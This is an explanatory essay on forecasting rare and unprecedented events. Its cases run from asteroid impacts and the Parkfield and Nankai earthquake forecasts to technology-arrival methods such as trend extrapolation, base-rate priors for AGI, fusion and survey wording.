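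D'Abramo does propose a discount, calculated by dividing the number of real impacts a year by the number of new asteroids a year that monitoring systems list as possible impactors. For an asteroid the size of Apophis, roughly 300 metres wide, the ratio is less than one in a million. In December 2004 the monitoring systems gave Apophis a 1-in-38 chance of hitting Earth in 2029, but older images ruled out that impact within days. The ratio is right only for someone who knows nothing about an asteroid except that it is on the list. Most listed asteroids have tiny impact probabilities, so the ratio is a poor guide to the rare one that reaches 3%.

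These forecasts work because astronomers know the forces on an asteroid very well. De Wit and colleagues calculated that the slight push an asteroid gets from giving off heat added only 5% to the uncertainty. The forecasts are possible only for known asteroids, and for the rest forecasters have only the rate of impacts.

### The Parkfield prediction

The plates on either side of a fault move past each other steadily while the fault stays stuck, so strain builds up until the fault slips. The risk of an earthquake should therefore be low just after the last one and rise with time. Seismologists tried hardest to predict a date this way at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California.

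Parkfield had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average one every 22 years. The last two began at the same place, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude-5.1 foreshock. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast with 95% confidence that the next would come within 5.2 years of 1988, and so before 1993. This was the first earthquake prediction that the US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, and it helped to bring a dense network of instruments to the area.

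The simplest version of the theory, the time-predictable model, calculates the wait until the next earthquake by dividing the slip in the last one by the speed at which strain builds up again. Bakun and Lindh took the slip as 60 cm and the speed as 2.8 cm a year, which gives a wait of 21 years. But they knew the model did not fit the record, because the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966 had released similar amounts of slip, yet the waits between them were 12 and 32 years. They therefore assumed the fault normally breaks at a fixed level of stress, occasionally early but never late. They treated 1934 as an early break and left it out when they fitted the dates.

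No such earthquake happened before 1993. The next one struck on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the window closed. It had no foreshock and began at the opposite end of the section from the 1966 earthquake. The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) concludes that the timing part of the forecast "clearly failed".

A note at the end of Bakun and Lindh's paper gives two other probabilities of an earthquake by spring 1993, 67% from a less rigid analysis and 31% from a memoryless process with the same average wait. Bakun and Lindh also warned that the 95% interval had very limited significance because it rested on so few earthquakes. Someone who had given equal weight to the 95% and the 31% should have favoured the memoryless process by about 14 to 1 once 1993 had passed without the earthquake. The odds would have been only about 2 to 1 if they had compared the 31% with the 67%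 instead. The missed forecast is therefore strong evidence against the narrow window, but only weak evidence against the idea that built-up strain matters.

Jackson and Kagan (2006) criticize the forecast more harshly in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*. They argue that it was too vague to count as a prediction in the seismologists' sense, that it relied on selected data, and that a simple model of chance would have led people to expect an earthquake like the one in 2004. The waits between earthquakes support the last point, since a memoryless process with an average wait of 21.9 years produces a wait of 38 years or more about 17% of the time.

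Two Stanford geophysicists, Jessica Murray and Paul Segall, tested the time-predictable model using measurements of the slip in 1966 and the strain since then. Stanford University's *Study casts doubt on validity of standard earthquake-prediction model* (2002) reports that they calculated the next Parkfield earthquake should have come between 1973 and 1987. They considered Parkfield ideal for the model because the fault there is unusually simple, and Segall doubted that the model would work anywhere else.

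Earthquakes that recur on one stretch of fault are nevertheless more regular than chance. Researchers can reject the memoryless model for most such sequences (Rubinstein et al., 2012). Regularity can be measured by dividing the standard deviation of the waits by their average, which gives 0 for perfectly regular earthquakes and 1 for a memoryless process. McGuire (2008) reports a ratio of about 0.37 for Parkfield and below 0.25 for most of the sequences in one study of large earthquakes in subduction zones, where one plate slides under another.

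This regularity narrows the date, but not by much. With the 2004 earthquake included, the average wait at Parkfield is 24.5 years. If the waits follow a gamma distribution, the curve Hill and colleagues used for influenza, the middle 80% would fall between about 14 and 37 years, a range of more than two decades. In a memoryless process, they would fall between about 3 and 56 years. The gamma range is narrower because strain has to build up again after each earthquake, which makes another one fairly unlikely in the years just afterward and a very long wait unlikely too.

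### Two official probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough, where one plate slides under another off Japan's Pacific coast, has produced earthquakes of about magnitude 8 at least nine times since 684. The last two came in 1944 and 1946. In September 2025, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published two sets of earthquake probabilities for the fault in its revised long-term assessment, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）*.

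One model uses only the dates of past earthquakes and gives an average wait of 117 years. The other adds how far each earthquake raised the ground at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku. The great earthquake of 1707 raised it more than the one in 1854, and the wait afterward was longer, 147 years compared with about 90. The 1946 earthquake was smaller still, so this model gives a shorter average wait of 96 years. The table gives each model's range from the assessment, and the chance for a memoryless process with an average wait of 117 years.

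| Period from January 2025 | Dates and uplift | Dates only | Memoryless process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | About 0–40% | 0.07–9% | 8% |
| 20 years | 20–80% | 6–30% | 16% |
| 30 years | 60–90% or more | 20–50% | 23% |
| 40 years | 80–90% or more | 40–70% | 29% |
| 50 years | About 90% or more | 60–90% | 35% |

Both models give a much higher probability of an earthquake within 50 years than a memoryless process would. They are far less informative about the next ten years, for which the model that uses the uplift gives a range from about zero to 40%. The two models' 30-year ranges do not overlap. Each range is a 70% credible interval, meaning that the true value has a 70% chance of falling inside it if the model is right, and it does not account for the chance that the model is wrong.

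In 2013 the model that uses only dates already gave a lower figure, 10–30%, according to a briefing paper from the headquarters (2025). That figure appeared in the explanatory notes, while the main text gave only the 60–70% from the time-predictable model. According to *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), an article from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), critics later objected that officials were ignoring errors in the uplift measurements and using a special method for this one fault.

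The headquarters considers neither model scientifically better, but it prefers that officials who need a number stress the higher one, on the principle of acting when in doubt. This is advice about safety and gives a forecaster no reason to think the higher figure more accurate. The evidence for that figure is weak, because the link between uplift and waiting time is based on only two complete waits. By chance alone, the longer wait would have followed the larger uplift half the time. The idea behind the link also failed at Parkfield. Still, a forecaster who must give one number has to weigh both models. Equal weights on rough midpoints of 75% and 35% give 55%, and someone persuaded by the Parkfield evidence would go lower.

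Before the revision, the headline probability for Nankai had risen from 60–70% in 2013 to about 80% in January 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025). It rose because time had passed, whereas the asteroid's probability changed because astronomers had new observations. The official 30-year probability of a large earthquake off Nemuro, in northern Japan, rose for the same reason in January 2026, from around 80% to around 90%. Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026) notes that such a figure keeps rising until the earthquake comes.

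A year without an earthquake should change a forecast in two opposite ways. In a model where strain builds up over time, it raises the chance of an earthquake in the coming year. But it is also evidence against any model in which the earthquake was likely by now, so forecasters should give more weight to models with longer waits. Forecasters who make only the first adjustment would become more and more certain of an earthquake while their model's predictions kept failing.

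### Advisories after a large earthquake

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude-7.1 earthquake struck the Hyuga-nada, the sea at the western end of the Nankai Trough. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a great Nankai earthquake was more likely than usual, and asked people to stay alert for a week. No great earthquake came that week. After an earthquake in Aichi Prefecture injured 24 people in November 2026, News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* described renewed worry about a great earthquake, which had still not happened. People were also told to expect similar shaking over the next week after a smaller earthquake, of magnitude 5.9, near Tokyo in August 2026, as The Japan Times reported in *Strong Kanto quake triggers warnings of similar shaking over next week* (2026).

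Such warnings are based on two patterns in aftershocks. The number of aftershocks per day is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the first earthquake, so day 10 has about a tenth as many as day 1. And earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Seismologists use these patterns to calculate the chance of an earthquake of any given size over the following days. Occasionally an aftershock is larger than the earthquake that set it off, and seismologists then call the first one a foreshock. Nobody can reliably tell a foreshock from an ordinary earthquake before the larger earthquake happens.

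Even a very crude rule can narrow the date of an earthquake. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. Applied to the world's earthquakes from 2000 to 2004, it correctly predicted about 5% of them, far more than expected by chance. But because every earthquake sets off an alarm, roughly 95% of the alarms were false. If 5% of earthquakes are followed by one at least as large, then about 0.5% are followed by one at least a full magnitude larger, such as a magnitude 8 after a magnitude 7.

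The danger doesn't end after a week. If the rate of aftershocks falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, as many occur between day 7 and day 49 as between day 1 and day 7. The length of an advisory is a judgement about how long people can stay on alert. The Seismological Society of Japan's 2024 monograph *等身大の地震学をどう社会に役立てるか* has a chapter on how uncomfortable the phrase "about one week" is.

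### The arithmetic of a warning sign

How much any warning sign should change a forecast depends on three numbers. The base rate b is the chance of the event in an ordinary period. The hit rate h is the share of events that the sign precedes. The false-alarm rate f is the share of periods without the event in which the sign appears anyway. The chance of the event once the sign has appeared is

P(event | sign) = h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b)).

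For a great Nankai earthquake, the model that uses only dates gives 20–50% over 30 years, which averages out to between one in 7,000 and one in 2,300 per week. Suppose the chance is one in 5,000 per week, that a magnitude-7 earthquake comes within the week before one great earthquake in 20, and that such an earthquake also happens without a great one following in one week out of 500, or about once a decade. In a million weeks there would then be:

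- 200 great earthquakes, 10 of them after an advisory and 190 without one;
- about 2,000 advisories with no great earthquake after them.

The chance of a great earthquake after an advisory is 10 in 2,010, or 0.5%. That is 25 times the base rate, but 199 in 200 advisories are still false alarms. If the base rate were one in 1,000, close to what the official 80% implied, the chance after an advisory would be 2.4%.

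Because great earthquakes are so rare, reducing false alarms would improve advisories more than finding a sign that precedes more of the earthquakes. Even if a magnitude-7 earthquake came before every great one, the chance of a great one after an advisory would be only about 9%. For advisories to be right half the time at the original hit rate, false alarms would have to be as rare as hits, at 10 in a million weeks. That is about one false alarm every 1,900 years, so nobody could confirm from experience that a warning sign was this good.

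Researchers who look for warning signs in past disasters can see how often a sign came before an event, but they rarely count how often it appeared when nothing followed. At Parkfield, an irrigation pipe that crossed the fault broke about nine hours before the 1966 earthquake. Without a record of how often pipes there broke in ordinary weeks, the break is almost no help in forecasting the next earthquake.

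### The threshold test

Before accepting a narrow date, a forecaster can ask whether a measurable quantity is moving towards a threshold, and whether anyone knows where that threshold is. For an asteroid, the answer to both is yes. The quantity is its position, and the threshold is the Earth's surface. Astronomers know the Earth's size without observing any impacts.

At Parkfield, scientists could follow the strain closely, using a laser system that detected changes of about a millimetre over distances of 5 to 8 kilometres. But they had inferred the breaking point from past earthquakes. If the fault can break after storing anywhere from 40 to 100 cm of slip, then at 2.8 cm a year the wait can be anywhere from 14 to 36 years, however precisely the strain is measured. At that rate, the fault had stored about 107 cm by 2004, compared with the 60 cm that Bakun and Lindh had assumed as the breaking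 point. The rate was also uncertain, because a magnitude-6.7 earthquake 40 kilometres away in 1983 had disturbed movement on the fault, and Bakun and Lindh did not know how this would affect the date.

The same questions explain why some other dangers have no useful date. Glaciologists can measure the height of an Antarctic ice cliff, but they disagree about how tall a cliff must be to collapse. Researchers can measure how immunity to old influenza strains fades, but nobody knows how far it has to fall before a new strain can cause a pandemic. In both cases measurements can show that the danger is growing, but not which year it will arrive.

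A foreshock fails the test altogether, because it doesn't show how close the fault is to breaking. It can still indicate that this week is more dangerous than last week, which is useful if people can take easy precautions.

When someone proposes a threshold, the simplest check is whether the quantity has already passed it without the event happening. At Parkfield, the quantity had passed the threshold without the predicted earthquake by the end of the 1980s, several years before the official forecast window closed.

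## Forecasting the arrival of a new technology

Forecasters in 1900 could not use the frequency of past first aeroplane flights to estimate when the first one would happen, because there had been none. Unlike an earthquake, a new technology is also something people are trying to bring about. Its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it arrives if it hasn't already, therefore depends on how many people are working on the problem and how much money they have. The rate can jump when one of them finds a method that works. If it is proportional to effort, tripling the effort makes arrival as likely in one year as it would otherwise have been in three. Every forecast of an invention's date therefore relies on a forecast of effort, which forecasters usually leave unstated.

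De Neufville, a professional forecaster writing for Metaculus, suggests forecasting an unprecedented event either by projecting a chain of events forward or by comparing the event with similar, more routine ones. In practice, technology forecasters extend a measured trend to a threshold, divide the goal into milestones, take a base rate from similar inventions, or ask experts.

### Extending a trend

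The time left is again the distance to the threshold divided by the speed. This method had one of its best results in chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the textbook writers Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line to the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The line reached his rating in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him. The forecasters had a steady trend and, just as important, a threshold on the same scale, because human players have ratings too.

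How far can a forecaster trust such a line? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They put themselves at each past date in turn, fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the forecaster has m yearly changes to work from and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

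τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The second comes from the error in the estimated slope, which pushes the forecast further off every year. In a 20-year forecast, the slope error accounts for four fifths of the squared error with five years of data and a little over a third with 33 years.

Errors did grow with the horizon in this way, but squared errors were about double what the simple model implied, because good years tended to follow good years. After correcting for this, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 years of data. By their figures, a typical error (one standard deviation) is about 16% after one year, a factor of 2.1 after ten years and a factor of 3.2 after twenty. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though they had less data there.

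The sample makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1950s did not know whether nuclear electricity would be one of the technologies that improved.

To convert an error in forecast cost into an error in the arrival date, we divide it by the yearly rate at which the cost falls. Solar modules became cheaper by about 10% a year, and at that rate a tenfold fall takes 23 years. The yearly shocks were about 15%, so the standard error in the rate is 15%/√33, or 2.6 percentage points. A tenfold fall takes 18 years if the rate is one standard error higher (12.6%) and 31 years if it is one standard error lower (7.4%). This 13-year spread doesn't include the effect of new shocks.

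The threshold can also be wrong or vague, though this matters much less when progress is fast. Suppose a technology becomes useful only at half the cost the forecaster assumed. The date is then seven years later for solar modules, 17 months later for transistors, whose cost fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year, and 35 years later for milk, whose cost fell at 2% a year.

These tests used products that were already on sale. To forecast when a technology will first arrive, a forecaster must also choose the right quantity to track. An observer in 1900 could have charted how engines were getting lighter for their power, but the Wright brothers' hardest problems were lift and control.

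It is also hard to tell from the trends how much extra effort would help. Some forecasters relate cost to cumulative production instead of time, a rule called Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their errors were highly correlated, even though the production-based forecasts used actual figures for future production. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly with time, so such records don't make clear whether building more would have brought the date forward.

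### Counting milestones

If no single quantity measures progress, a forecaster can list the steps that remain. Suppose an invention needs three steps in sequence. Each takes ten years on average, and the time already spent on a step doesn't change its expected remaining wait. The total wait then follows a gamma distribution, which Hill and colleagues used for influenza strains that need several mutations. The median wait is 27 years, and the middle 80% of waits runs from 11 to 53 years. Once two steps are complete, the median remaining wait is seven years, and the middle 80% runs from 1 to 23 years.

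The forecast will be too early if the list omits a necessary step, and too late if the technology can be built without one of the listed steps. The steps are also not independent, because success on the first attracts money and people to the second. If three steps each have a 50% chance of being completed by 2040, the chance of completing all three by then is 12.5% if they are independent, but 32% if each later step has an 80% chance given success on the one before.

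### Base rates from similar inventions

Some forecasters set aside the details and ask how long ambitious projects usually take. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful version of this approach. It forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

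The starting point is the rule of succession. Counting each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which founded the field of AI, as a failed trial gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. Under the rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20%. But, as with reactors, the rule also implies a 50% chance in the first year, counting from the conference, and a 91% chance within the first ten. Worse, the ten-year figure rises to 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year.

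Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In terms of the imaginary records used earlier for reactors, this amounts to one success in N years. After n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1).

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The failures have hardly mattered, since they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson's table shows how the answer for 2036 changes with the two main choices:

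| First-year chance | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

(Around 2000, computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols.)

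The start date matters a good deal if the forecaster was optimistic at the start, and very little otherwise. The chance of success in the first year matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out the failures. Allowing for that, the comparison suggests a first-year chance of between 1 in 50 and 1 in 300. Notable mathematical conjectures, a less relevant comparison with better data, had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson settles on a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with a best guess of 1 in 300.

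Davidson accounts for research effort by changing what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI, the estimate rises to 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so many trials would fit into the next 16 years. Davidson's weighted average of the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, was 8%. Other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

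The rule leaves out all evidence about how close the technology is. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made the near-term figures too high, because the AI systems of the time were far from AGI. It would make them too low if a laboratory were one step from building the technology. The result is a sensible starting point, but a forecaster who knows anything about the technology should adjust it.

### Flight and the chain reaction

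In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on 17 December 1903. Wilbur said the mistake had shocked him so much that he had avoided predictions ever since.

Hardly anyone alive was better placed to judge. But the remark followed a bad season, in which their glider had produced far less lift than published tables promised. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes themselves. Wilbur had apparently projected the rate of progress from just before they removed the main obstacle. (The only evidence for the remark is the brothers' own recollection, and a speaker at a banquet has reasons to improve a story.)

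On 12 September 1933, *The Times* of London reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that bombarding atoms with protons was a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. He added that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Rutherford was right about protons but wrong to extend his judgement to every other method, including those nobody had thought of.

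The report annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard when he read it in London. In recollections published after his death, Szilard described waiting at a traffic light soon afterwards and realising that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934, but did not know which element would do this, and spent years investigating the wrong ones. The mechanism gave him good reason to think that a chain reaction might be possible, but without knowing the element he could not forecast when it would be achieved.

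The missing step came in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin split uranium. According to Szilard, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi early in 1939 about the chance of a chain reaction. Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when Rabi pressed for a number, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

By March, experiments at Columbia University, including Fermi's own, had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The 10% was an estimate of the chance that a chain reaction could work, with no date attached. It was out of date within weeks because a quick experiment could test the most doubtful step. Nobody could have made a useful list of milestones before fission was discovered. Afterwards, most of the remaining steps were ones a government at war could pay for, such as producing enough pure graphite and uranium. Fermi's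 team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

### What reviews of old forecasts found

People retell these stories because a great expert turned out to be too pessimistic, so the stories do not show how often experts err that way. Measuring how often they do requires collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge them. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) checked forecasts made by several methods. There were 310 in all, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *Retrospective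 Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered only forecasts for ten or more years ahead, on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used 81 statements about the year 2020 from works of the 1990s, one of them a novel.

| Review | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
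| Albright, 100 forecasts | Eight judges on average rated it a good forecast that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, 310 forecasts | The event came within 30% of the forecast horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins, 435 forecasts | The same, or within the forecaster's own range | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti, 81 forecasts | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

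Most of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2020 is correct only if the technology first appears between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti would also count the forecast as correct if the technology appeared in 1998. They scored whether the technology existed by a deadline, which is easier to predict than when it would arrive. They also dropped the qualifications that forecasters had attached to their predictions, and their ten judges all worked for the US Army.

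Forecasters can do well on such a test and still be badly overconfident. Muehlhauser (2016) writes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90–95% of their list to come true, though he concedes that their book is ambiguous about this. The forecasts the judges rated highest included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. They rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives lowest.

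Forecasts about computing and information technology were consistently more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing that were already visible in 1967.

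Accuracy also depended on the method. In the Mullins sample, forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert panels 16%, but nearly all the panel forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, which weakens the comparison. RAND had developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated questionnaires and see feedback between rounds (National Academies, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Fye and colleagues also found numerical methods the most accurate. In their study, experts had the highest share of forecasts whose events happened at all, while numerical methods were best at the timing, so expert opinion is better evidence of whether a technology will arrive than of when.

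The reviews seem to disagree about how the horizon affects accuracy. Fye and colleagues found that long-range forecasts were much worse. Mullins found almost the same success rate for forecasts ten years ahead (34%) and more than twenty years ahead (36%). But the 30% rule allows an error of three years at a horizon of ten years and nine years at a horizon of thirty, so equal success rates still mean larger errors in years for longer forecasts.

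Mullins reports that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, as do Fye and colleagues. These comparisons undercount early forecasts because they include only events that have happened. They leave out forecasts whose dates have passed without the event occurring, all of which were too early. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had not arrived by 2000. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) found the same tendency in large German and Austrian surveys. Respondents who considered themselves more expert were more optimistic, and those working in business were more optimistic than academics or officials.

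So forecasts tend to give dates that are too early, with important exceptions. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* lists computers and wireless telephones as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors. The reviews would mostly miss such cases, since they start from forecasts that somebody made. Kott and Perconti call this gap a "profound limitation" of their study. The reviews also leave out forecasts too vague or obscure to check. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts.

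### Fusion

Fusion power is the best-known example of a technology whose predicted arrival kept being pushed back. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

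Fusion has long been known to be possible, since the Sun runs on it and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules out. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a fusion power station is still several steps away.

Davidson's formula by itself produces a forecast date that recedes. Suppose the first-year chance was 1 in 50 and serious work began in 1951. The median wait was then 49 years, which points to 2000. After 75 years of failure, the median wait is 124 years, which points to 2150. Each year without success adds a year to the median wait, so the median date moves back by two years. Anyone who counts the progress since 1951 as evidence will find this too pessimistic, but the formula shows that a forecaster can keep postponing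 the date and still reason consistently.

Some of the dates also depended on funding that never came. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five levels of spending. The planners expected a demonstration power plant in 1990 at the highest level, in 2005 at the second lowest, and never at the lowest. US spending later fell below even the lowest level, so the failure to build a plant by 1990 or 2005 is little evidence that the planners were wrong about the physics. Lack of money does not explain every delay, though. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed in 2006 to build the experimental reactor ITER in France and planned to start it in 2016. The 2024 schedule puts the start of research operations in 2034.

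## Asking people for dates and small probabilities

In 1955, Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion within two decades without specifying what would count. A laser shot in 2022 met a loose definition, but fusion has still not met a stricter one that requires supplying energy to a power grid. Forecasters of unprecedented events often have little to go on except other people's judgement, and the answers they get depend heavily on how they ask.

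### Writing the question

A good forecasting question settles five things in advance. For fusion power, they could be:

1. The event: a fusion plant supplies electricity to a public grid.
2. The threshold: it supplies at least 100 megawatts more than it uses, averaged over 30 days.
3. The judge: the UN's nuclear agency or, if it no longer keeps such records, a named substitute.
4. The closing date: 31 December 2045.
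5. "Whether" separately from "when": "Will this happen before 2150?", followed by "If it does, by what year is it as likely as not to have happened?"

Even professional forecasting platforms often have to cancel questions or settle disputes about what happened. Skipping a step makes cancellations and disputes more likely, and can make the answers misleading even before anything has happened.

The choice of event can move a forecast by decades. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, collects the answers that superforecasters gave in and just after a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. They considered several events that people might loosely call the arrival of AGI:

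| What has to happen | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|
| One AI system passes four stated tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much as that would | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in one year beats the previous record by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 |

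These are different events, so the answers can all be reasonable. But a reader who saw only the first row would think superforecasters expected AGI by 2060, while one who saw only the third would think they considered it unlikely even by 2070.

Thresholds matter most for extreme events. The same tournament defined human extinction as a population below 5,000, a loss of 99.99994% of the people now alive. A disaster that killed 99.9% would leave about 8 million survivors and would not count as extinction. One reader of the results suspected that many forecasters had instead estimated the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% of humanity, which is presumably much more likely.

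The second row of the table names Bostrom as the judge, which avoids an argument about the meaning of "AGI". But forecasters then have to predict his opinion as well as the technology. He was born in 1973, so a question like this that runs to 2100 needs a rule for replacing him.

A forecast with no closing date can never be proved wrong, and it is hard to tell what people mean if they aren't asked for a probability. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years cannot explain gaps of that size, so some people apparently agree with a statement that they would give less than a 50% chance.

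Asking forecasters only when an event will happen assumes that it will happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that fusion power will ever be practical and that, if it is, the median date is 2060. Asked for a year, this forecaster may well say 2060, and the researchers running the survey will record a 50% chance of practical fusion by then. The forecaster actually believes the chance is 60% × 50%, or 30%.

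### Years, probabilities, tasks and occupations

A forecaster can be asked for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it will happen by a given year, such as 2050. If the forecaster has a settled probability distribution over arrival dates, both answers will fit it. But in surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, those asked for the probability by a fixed year gave answers that implied later dates than those asked for the year at a fixed probability.

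Neither format is obviously better. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares them using simulations and surveys of 1,147 people. In the simulations, questions that fix the probability revealed forecasters' underlying skill. A survey can give each format to half of its respondents and publish both curves, so readers can see how much the forecast depends on the format.

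The wording of the event made a much larger difference. In the group's 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents forecast when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

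Perhaps "all occupations" makes people think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, or of customers who would rather deal with a person, although the question was about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Whatever the reason, the respondents did not have a stable date in mind. Anyone using either date has to allow for an error of decades from the wording alone, before considering whether the researchers know enough to answer.

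### A vote share reported as a probability

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The researchers wanted a question they could later score, so they asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow.

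The panel's first report presented these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress. But a vote share is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will recognise it. If it does not, a share b will choose "rapid" anyway. The vote share the expert should expect is

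p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a is 90% and b is 10%, an answer of 23% means p is about 16%. If the panel is less reliable, with a at 80% and b at 20%, the same answer means p is 5%. If a is 60% and b is 5%, p is 33%, again for an answer of 23%. The answer always equals p only if the whole panel is sure to get it right.

Readers on an online forum pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal writes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the team maintained the error did not affect the report's main findings. That may be true, since most of the survey asked about measurable quantities such as electricity use. But anyone who quoted the 23% as a probability was quoting a number the experts never gave.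 The blogger suggests asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding separate questions that can be checked against what happens.

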